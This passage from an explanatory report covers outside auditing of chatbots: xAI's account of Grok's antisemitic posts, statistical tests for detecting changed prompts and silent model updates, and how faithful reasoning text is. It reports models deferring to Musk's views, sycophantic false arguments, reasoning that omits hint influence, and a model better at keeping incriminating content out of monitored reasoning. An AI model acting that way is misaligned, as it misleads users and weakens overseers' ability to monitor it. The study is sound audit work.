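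xAI used ablation to find the harmful lines, which means removing one component and measuring how the behaviour changes. It named three. The first described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together these lines led the bot to put engagement above its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

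xAI could run this experiment better than anyone, since it had the model, the code and the threads. It did not publish the results, though. A reader of the statement cannot tell how often the bot produced antisemitic replies with each line and without it, how many replies xAI collected, or whether it removed the lines singly or together. The statement also never mentions the published line about politically incorrect claims, which was probably in force for most of those 16 hours. The old instructions may have been enough by themselves, or they may have needed the published line as well.

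Later events are weak evidence that the published line was not enough on its own to cause the outbreak. Grok 4's prompt also permitted politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. On 15 July xAI brought back a prompt for the public bot that allowed them too. The Decoder's account of the Times analysis mentions no second outbreak afterwards. But by then the model and some of the other instructions had changed.

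Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot and called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Such posts seriously weaken Musk's explanation and the part of xAI's account about echoing a thread. They weaken the rest of xAI's account less, because an instruction not to fear giving offence can affect a reply to a harmless post.

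On 12 July Musk wrote, in a post that Maginative reproduces, that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". On the same day xAI said publicly that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

These statements conflict less than they seem to. xAI was explaining what had changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk was complaining about how the model responds to instructions in general, and how hard it was to find wording that avoided both political extremes. New code could explain why the behaviour began and ended so abruptly without any change to the weights. But a differently trained model might have responded to the same three lines with nothing worse than bad jokes. xAI's use of "independent" is believable if it means only that the weights did not change that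 night. Its ablations could not have established that the weights had nothing to do with the result, because they varied the instructions and, judging by the statement, never the model.

The table sets out how far someone outside xAI could check each claim.

| Claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The published prompt allowed politically incorrect claims (press reports) | The text itself, in xAI's public archive |
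| That line caused the posts (press reports) | Partly, by replaying saved threads with and without it |
| Faulty code added retired instructions for 16 hours (xAI) | Not directly, although the times of the posts could contradict it |
| Three of those instructions did the harm (xAI) | Partly, by replay, after xAI published them and while Grok 3 was available |
| No other service was affected (xAI) | Partly, from conversations that people had in the private app during those hours |
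| The weights had not changed (one reading of xAI's statement) | No |
| The foundation model contained too much "garbage" (Musk) | No, since a failed prompt shows only that this prompt failed |

The times of the posts deserve more attention than they got, because the appended instructions cannot have caused anything Grok wrote before 11 p.m. on 7 July. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* quotes a reply in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at major film studios and agreed that this influences what the studios produce. If Grok posted that reply before the faulty update, some of the antisemitism had another source, and the published prompt would again be a strong candidate.

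Replaying the archived prompt for 8 July would have been misleading, because the archive did not contain the appended lines. If xAI is right that no other service was affected, the API would also have behaved normally. A researcher who ran the replay that afternoon might have ruled out the system prompt as the cause, when the added instructions were responsible.

Once xAI had published the lines, a better test was possible using threads from X instead of survey questions, because an instruction to reflect a post's tone has little effect on a question with no tone. xAI says it checked its fix by simulating the threads that had triggered the bot's behavior. An outsider could have tested the three suspect lines and the published one by including or omitting each, which makes 16 versions of the prompt. With 20 saved threads and 50 replies per thread for each version, the test would have required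 16,000 replies. It would have shown which lines mattered and whether they worked only in combination, but not whether xAI's servers added them that night.

xAI made a change in mid-July that was easier to inspect. It edited Grok 4's prompt, partly because the model had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison could point to the public record of the edit. The edit added a line requiring responses to stem from "independent analysis". Anyone with API access could have run the model with and without this line.

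### Detecting a new prompt without seeing it

Even when a provider publishes nothing, an outsider can test whether the replies have changed in a way that new instructions might explain. Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical test for this purpose in *Don't Change My View*. Others had designed the test to check whether a service was using a particular known system prompt.

The auditor writes a few open questions about a sensitive topic, collects several replies to each, and repeats this later. A program turns every reply into an embedding, as in the word-by-word test of a message, and averages the embeddings in each batch. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and decreases as they diverge.

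To learn how low the similarity could fall by chance, the program pools the old and new replies to each question, deals them at random into two new batches, and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (shuffles with a similarity as low as the observed one, or lower) / (all shuffles).

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles are at least as dissimilar as the real batches, p is 0.012. Shuffling only within each question prevents an answer about abortion from being swapped with one about taxes. One question with six replies is not enough. The replies can form two batches of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the batches leaves the similarity the same, so p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With two such questions there are 400 ways, and the minimum is 0.005.

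Kröger and Barkett tried the test on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They compared neutral prompts with prompts that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts instructed the model to let its belief guide its answers without mentioning it, and the questions were about politics in general. They also rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to give it a conservative Christian slant. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

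These rates are excellent, but the cases were fairly easy, since most of the prompts were short and artificial. All 37 successes with Grok involved the same altered prompt, so they show that the test reliably catches that alteration, but not that it would catch others.

The test is also very sensitive, which is a weakness in an audit of political stance. Even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can set it off. In the reproduced text of xAI's July statement, one of the retired instructions begins "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" among the three that xAI blamed, and a difference that small might be enough to trigger an alarm. After an alarm, someone therefore needs to read and score the replies to see whether their stance has moved and in which direction. Regular monitoring also produces false alarms, about one a week for an auditor who tests 20 topics weekly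 at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Kröger and Barkett assume that the model stays fixed. If a provider retrains it, the replies change and the test flags them just the same, so the test can detect a change but can't show that the prompt caused it.

Its original purpose suggests another use. Before trusting a replay, an auditor could send the same posts to the live bot and to the API with the archived prompt, and test whether the replies differ. A clear difference would suggest that the archive is incomplete or that the API does not match the bot. Search results and length limits would also cause differences, so the auditor would need to know how much the replies normally differ. A sudden increase in that difference on 8 July would have been a good reason to doubt the published prompt.

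### How much of a reply comes from the prompt

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied the related problem of how the owner of a system prompt can tell that someone else has copied it. They wrote three system prompts for each of eight sets of questions: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. Running these on four models produced 288,000 responses. A prompt's fingerprint is the average embedding of the replies it produces to each question. A suspect service matches if its replies are closer to the original prompt's fingerprint than replies under the different-task prompt are.

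The accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a question put to a copy scores higher than one put to an unrelated service. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When both services used the same model, the average AUC was 0.876. A single question can therefore mislead, but combining 25 was enough for a reliable verdict in most cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that the choice of prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variance in the output. This figure is an average over seven sets of questions, and the results varied widely. The share was 1.7 per cent for MMLU, a collection of exam questions with fixed answers. It was 42.9 per cent for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, probably because prompts affect how a model lays out its working. We therefore can't conclude from the average that about a quarter of a given chatbot's behaviour comes from its system prompt.

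The share also depends on which prompts the researchers happened to compare. Take two prompts, each used for half the replies. If their average scores differ by *d*, and scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of *σ*, the prompt's share of the variance is

d² / (d² + 4σ²).

With the same model and questions, the share is 20 per cent if *d* equals *σ*, 6 per cent if the prompts are half as far apart, and 50 per cent if they are twice as far apart. The share for Grok's prompts of 6 and 11 July therefore can't be worked out from a study of prompts for medical questions and news summaries. The scores in this study were also similarities between embeddings, which could barely change when an answer switches from one candidate to another, even if the switch matters a great deal to a voter.

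Fingerprints are sensitive to style. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to the copied prompt asking for a formal academic tone, and left the task instructions unchanged. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and the replies are short, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing. On MMLU it stayed at about 0.86. An auditor who relied on fingerprints could therefore mistake a new style for a new policy, and a provider could hide a familiar set of instructions by changing the tone.

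Rewording the prompt without changing its style had much less effect. Even after a complete rewrite that kept the same function, the AUC was at least 0.889. This helps someone trying to show that a prompt was copied, but it limits what a match can prove about an extracted prompt. Even if a supposed copy of Grok's secret instructions reproduces Grok's behaviour in a replay, the real instructions may be worded quite differently.

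Changing the model also weakens the fingerprint. When the original and the copy ran on different models, the average AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.725, and a few comparisons scored worse than chance. If a provider replaces the model but keeps the same instructions, an auditor may fail to recognise them.

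## Detecting that the model behind the name has changed

Anyone who replays old instructions, or attributes a difference between last month's answers and this month's to something other than the model, assumes that the model has stayed the same. Usually the only evidence for this is the model's name. Some kinds of name guarantee more than others, but even the strictest kind in common use leaves much of what shapes a response unspecified.

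### What a name fixes

A product name is the least reliable sign that the model is still the same, since a provider can update the model and keep the name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant. Developers can also call a model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at different models over time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and its *Changelog* (2026) warns that the company will keep updating the underlying model regularly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

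A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, which often ends in a date, as in "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". A name without a date isn't necessarily an alias. Anthropic says that "claude-sonnet-4-6", for example, is a snapshot.

An older page of Anthropic's documentation told developers that model snapshots with the same date are "identical across all platforms" and "do not change". In newer documentation, Anthropic says only that the weights stay the same. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. For example, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update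 the most likely cause.

A snapshot can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may refuse a question on one service and answer it on the other.

### Change detection as a hypothesis test

Since the name doesn't settle the matter, a tester has to compare outputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, set this up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters, its weights, are the same at two times:

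H₀: θ₀ = θ₁.

The tester collects replies at both times and rejects H₀ if they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. Rejecting H₀ when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and keeping it when something has changed is a miss. For a fixed number of replies, a stricter threshold for rejection reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Continuous monitoring makes both problems worse. A tester who checks a model every hour at the usual threshold of 0.05 will get about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. A stricter threshold requires more replies, which cost money. Even the 40 or so replies needed to distinguish a flattery rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 come to roughly 105 million words a year, if collected hourly at 300 words each. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, that tried to monitor five APIs with a standard set of benchmarks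 and stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

### Prompts on which two words tie

Their own method, B3IT, needs only the first token of each reply. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

Suppose two tokens are in the running and the first scores higher by *g*. At temperature *T*, the sampling formula given earlier makes its probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

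If the scores tie, p is 50 per cent at any temperature. If a small update then raises the first token's score by 0.01, p rises to 50.25 per cent at a temperature of 1, a change that would take a huge number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995 per cent, so a prompt that used to give both tokens equally often now almost always gives the first. If the first token had already been ahead by 1, the same update would have made no visible difference at the low temperature, because the system would already have been picking that token every time.

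Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. In the case of two, the signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well the best possible test can do is

SNR² = p(1 − p) × s² / T²,

where *s* measures how strongly the update moves the two scores apart. With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. With any gap *g*, p(1 − p) is roughly exp(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. A low temperature therefore makes nearly all prompts useless for detecting a small change and a few of them extremely sensitive.

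Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers. They turn out to be common in practice, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rounding and variations in the servers' arithmetic. The procedure is simple:

1. Send many very short prompts, often a single token, three times each at temperature 0.
2. Keep prompts that give more than one first token, and choose five of them.
3. Collect 50 replies to each of the five as a reference.
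4. Later, collect three more replies to each and compare.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm whenever a word appears in one batch and not in the other. If the model used to choose equally between two words and an update makes it always choose one, this rule will almost never miss the change, because it would do so only if all 50 reference replies were that same word. But with only three new replies, false alarms are common. Even if nothing has changed, all three will be the same word 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 per cent of the time, which triggers the alarm. With ten new replies, this falls to 0.2 per cent.

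Chauvin and colleagues use only three replies per prompt by averaging a graded measure, the total variation distance, over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the words' frequencies in the two batches. If the reference batch is split evenly between two words, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model therefore averages 0.25, and it reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts each give three identical replies, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. With hourly checks, this would still happen by chance about nine times a year. In their field test, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

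### How well the method works

The researchers first tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by known amounts, through fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They again measured accuracy by AUC, here the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Even after a single step of fine-tuning on one example, B3IT scored 0.87.

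They then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and found at least one on 73 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the budget. In an earlier round they had monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirms one of these, on 29 January 2026, when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one twice the size. Two further changes, in a DeepSeek model at other hosts, may reflect a similar replacement that Together AI had announced six days earlier. The other five have no public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether they were important updates, trivial ones or false alarms.

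The monitored endpoints were cheap and mostly unlike the products in which people notice flattery. The method requires the user to set the temperature and see the first token the model produces, so it would be hard to apply to a consumer app, where the user can do neither. Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept a temperature setting and that thinking can't be switched off in Google's Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. B3IT failed on two endpoints because the reasoning trace was hidden.

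### What an alarm leaves open

The null hypothesis is about the weights, but the test measures outputs, and many things can break a tie. Chauvin and colleagues list fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, new system prompts, different graphics processors or compiler settings, and requests that go to a misconfigured server. Another possible cause is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to make a model cheaper to run. An alarm is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but much weaker evidence that the weights have.

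Real incidents have had several of these kinds of cause. Together AI's redirect replaced the whole model. Grok's public bot misbehaved in July 2025 because, by xAI's account, a code update added old instructions to its input. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. An alarm would have looked the same in each case. The Claude bugs might well have escaped detection, since a fault in one request out of six would turn an even split between two words into at most 58 to 42, too small a shift to detect with three replies per prompt.

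An alarm from B3IT, like one from Kröger and Barkett's test for new prompts, is weak evidence about tone or stance. The model's first word after a meaningless one-token prompt can change while its rate of flattery stays exactly the same. This is roughly the reverse of Kaplan's result, in which the weights had changed considerably but the answers to his questions had not. B3IT is best used as a cheap first check. If it detects a change, the tester can pay to test the model on a few hundred business plans and see whether praise has become more common.

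Comparing hosts can narrow down the cause a little. If five hosts serve the same open model and only one sets off an alarm, that host has probably changed something on its own servers. This comparison isn't possible for a model that only one company serves.

### The same questions, months apart

Repeating an audit is slower and costs more, but it measures the behaviour people care about. In the best-known early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. As Facchini recounts, they found large differences between the two months in how a model with the same name handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, while OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. The systems they tested are long out of date, but the problem remains, and two more recent comparisons show it in tone and in judgement.

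In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people drifting into delusion. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Each conversation started from one of 14 openings, such as the user's belief that lifts and hallway lights were responding to their state of mind. Graders marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, including disagreeing and suggesting outside help. They weighted each instance by its strength.

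In early October 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5 through the API, using the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". They compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted, which used the same alias and the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour was more common, by a margin of the same order.

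An AI grader produced both ratios. People graded only the October conversations, and by their grades helpful behaviour led by a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size. A difference in procedure between the test runs is less likely to explain so large a reversal, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both months.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change dramatically although the model, product, interface and version remain the same. But an unchanged alias doesn't show that the model stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation said that "gpt-5-chat-latest" pointed to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so the company may simply have switched the alias to a new snapshot. The comparison does show that a result for an alias can be badly out of date within two months.

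The alias's behaviour also did not always match the app's at a given time. For GPT-4o, human graders scored harmful behaviour at an average of 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, and the app suggested outside help about 40 times as often as the API did. One possible reason is that ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations to other models, which Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of in the API.

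### A dated snapshot after one year

Facchini's study, which looked at judgement rather than tone, is a harder test because it returned to a dated snapshot. A model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each run sent each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run.

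Facchini ran this on gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and again five weeks after that. The two September runs used byte-for-byte identical prompts. The table gives some of the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
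|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than ordinary one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A joint test of all nine effects Facchini measured gave a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern had probably changed.

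It is much less clear which effects changed. The 5,400 requests used only 36 founders' names, and a model may react oddly to some of them, so Facchini treated each name, rather than each request, as an independent observation. He also corrected for having run nine tests. By that standard, no single effect changed significantly, though several moderate shifts can be convincing together. Even the disappearance of the premium for French names, which rests on six French names and six American ones, was not significant. Treating every request as independent would have made the fall in the elite premium significant, with a p-value of 0.029 instead of 0.585.

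The October run is a rough null test. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved ten times as far in the year as in the five weeks. But for three of the nine effects, including the one for female founders, the yearly change was at most 1.8 times the five-week change and may be ordinary variation. One repeat is also limited evidence of how much variation is ordinary. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, with the same name and settings, which is more than GPT-4.1's moved in a year. Facchini cannot say whether this was a real change or noise.

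He also leaves open the cause of the change in GPT-4.1. The outputs can't show whether OpenAI altered the way it served the model or put a different model behind the identifier, and he claims only that what the identifier returned had changed. His program did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, so he has to infer even the first model's identity from the code he ran. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model. A change in how OpenAI served the model is therefore plausible, but no document confirms that it happened here.

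Outsiders will soon be unable to investigate further. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down this snapshot on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated policy for such models is to give six, with exceptions for safety and compliance. Facchini had audited three other models in 2025. Their makers had already retired two of them, and the hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service he used. An outsider who wants to compare a chatbot with its predecessor has to collect the predecessor's answers while it is still running.

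### What providers disclose

Outsiders would have less need to infer changes if companies recorded them publicly. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change that materially affects behaviour a silent update, and their Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well outsiders can follow what providers do after release. It has 29 questions for each company that develops and serves its own models, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The nine companies they scored averaged 16.4 points out of 37 (44.4 per cent). OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

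| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Puts versions or dates in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |

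Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, so a lack of evaluations doesn't explain the last row. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for systems it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can use a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't say whether that is one of the systems OpenAI evaluated. Anthropic comes closest to identifying what it evaluated, because it names the snapshot. Even then, an outsider has to take the company's word that the same weights, instructions and filters produced a given response. If a report found little sycophancy but a user saw a lot, the user couldn't tell whether the report was wrong or described a different system.

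Changelogs are better at recording launches than changes in behaviour. Eight of the nine companies keep one, but only three or four describe how existing models have changed (the paper gives both figures). Terms of service can also make changes harder to detect. Six companies restrict benchmarking, or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it.

One person scored the companies, and a second author, either Bucknall or Abraham, then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody scored the companies independently, so a difference of a point or two between them means little. The scorecard also relies on public documents and ordinary API access. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence of a practice, so a company may keep excellent internal records and still score badly. The public record is still what matters to an outsider trying to explain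 a change in tone. The zeros also depend less on one rater's judgement than the totals do, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if anything in them changes. An auditor who records the hash can request exactly the same version months later, provided Replicate still runs it and reports the hash honestly.

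## Whether the chatbot's own explanation can be believed

A user who wonders why a chatbot praised a weak business plan can ask it, but the answer, a self-explanation, is hard to check. Many current models also write reasoning text before the response, and some apps display all or part of it. An app may also show an action record, which lists operations its software carried out for the model, such as web searches. These three sources are produced differently and deserve different amounts of trust.

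### An explanation is another response

When the user asks "Why did you call my plan brilliant?", the model generates an answer the same way it generates any other text, using the conversation and anything else in its input. If the input includes a note about the user's lost job, the answer can mention it, much as ChatGPT's answer to Willison attributed the Half Moon Bay sign to something he had said before. But the input doesn't include what the model would have written without the note.

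Many other possible causes never appear in the input. The model receives no account of how post-training rewarded praise, why a router chose it, or which random draw produced "strong" instead of "thin". If the conversation has moved to a different model, the model explaining the reply did not write it. A model can still produce a convincing reason because, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, training data include many examples of introspection for it to imitate.

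A chatbot's account of itself can also come from other people's posts. In a statement that Willison reproduces, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI then instructed Grok not to trust third-party sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. Grok's explanation of its antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 was also unreliable. According to PolitiFact, it attributed them to "an earlier model iteration", which matches neither Musk's explanation nor xAI's.

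### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

In another case that week, a record of the chatbot's actions was much better evidence. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the newly released Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok wrote in its reasoning text that it had no personal opinions. The app then showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X limited to Musk's posts about the conflict. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

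The record is strong evidence that these searches took place because the app's software runs them, whereas a model can claim in a reply to have looked something up without having done so. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that people could "watch it literally do a search on X". He reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt and knew of two other examples. The Decoder reports that TechCrunch saw a similar search for a question about US immigration, while a question about the best type of mango led to no mention of Musk. These reports show that the behaviour recurred, but not how often. In one user's run, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

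The record doesn't show that Musk's posts determined the answer. Grok might have said "Israel" without them. Answers can also differ by chance between runs, so to measure the posts' influence, someone would have to ask the question many times, supplying Musk's posts in half the runs and another person's in the rest.

The record also doesn't explain why Grok searched for Musk. The system prompt was the obvious place to look, so Willison asked Grok for it and for the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Grok's answers were self-reports too, but it gave them readily, and one instruction allowed it to reveal its guidelines if a user asked. They make a hidden instruction about Musk less likely but don't rule it out. According to xAI, the public bot had received instructions only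 days earlier that were missing from the published prompt.

Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred from its identity that it should look up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. The prompt said that xAI had built it, and it had learned that Musk owns xAI. When Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok did not keep to the single word requested and produced a long reply with a table comparing the arguments. This gives his guess some support, but he reports only one run of each version.

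Other evidence fits the guess less well. The reasoning text gave Musk's "influence" as the reason for the search and did not mention that he owned the company. eWeek cites a France 24 test that used the question "Should we colonize Mars?", which is not a request for Grok's own view. Musk is so prominent in debates about Mars that his posts could have seemed relevant even if he had not owned xAI.

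Two days after Willison's post, The Decoder found a comment in Grok's updated prompt in which developers wrote that forming preferences from their public statements was not the desired policy, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July xAI gave an account close to Willison's. The company said that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that it has no opinion as an AI, but knows that it is xAI's Grok 4 and searches for what xAI or Musk has said to align itself with the company.

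This confirmation makes the identity explanation more likely, because xAI had the model and could examine many more runs than any outsider. But the explanation is still far from certain. xAI published no counts or experiments, and Willison's explanation was already public. The company also had an incentive to blame an unfortunate inference by the model rather than training that had rewarded agreement with its owner.

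The two explanations may both be partly right. A model can know who owns its developer without deferring to the owner, so the tendency to defer probably came from training, which would explain why xAI planned to fix the model as well as the prompt. A direct test of the identity explanation would have been to remove "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" from the prompt, or name another company, and count the searches for Musk. Neither Willison's post nor xAI's statement includes this test.

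### How often reasoning text mentions the cue

Grok's reasoning text at least mentioned Musk. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer, and they usually test this by planting a cue, such as a hint, in the prompt. If the cue changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used such cues to show that models' step-by-step explanations often left out the real influence. When hints changed the answers in a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

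In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the 2025 experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the hints that added text. He then used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

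| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

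The hint about an expert, which Young classes as sycophancy, is the one most like a user's stated opinion. It is also the hint on which the methods disagree most. The keyword method accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Perhaps the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued for his answer as if they had reached it independently. A reader of such reasoning would know that the hint was present but might underestimate its effect.

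The rates also varied by model, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent as judged by Claude, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, far above the earlier figure of 39 per cent. But Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed. He ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the hints' apparent influence may be ordinary variation between runs.

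The final answers disclosed much less than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, finds that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of influenced cases. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but that is a strong reading, because the prompt asked them to select one option and so gave them little reason to discuss the hint in the answer. Even so, someone who reads only the answer will miss many influences that the reasoning text would have revealed.

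Whether a model mentions a cue is an imperfect test of whether its explanation is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint while checking its finished answer, even if the hint played no part in its reasoning. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, if the professor's opinion led a model to notice a sound argument, that argument would be a real but incomplete explanation of the model's answer.

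Sycophantic reasoning often includes false arguments, which can mislead a reader more than an omission would. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final decisions, but that models sometimes used one-sided arguments or faulty calculations to justify agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines the sentences in a small Llama model's reasoning that most strongly pushed it towards a user's wrong answer. An AI classifier labelled 41 per cent of them as plausible but false arguments, and 22 per cent as deferring to the user's suggestion. A reader could recognise the deference as sycophancy, but might take a false argument for an honest mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the user's opinion can take effect inside the network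 before the model has retrieved an answer.

Reasoning text may also be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts fear Astra's architecture could encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning never appears as text.

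### Testing an explanation by its predictions

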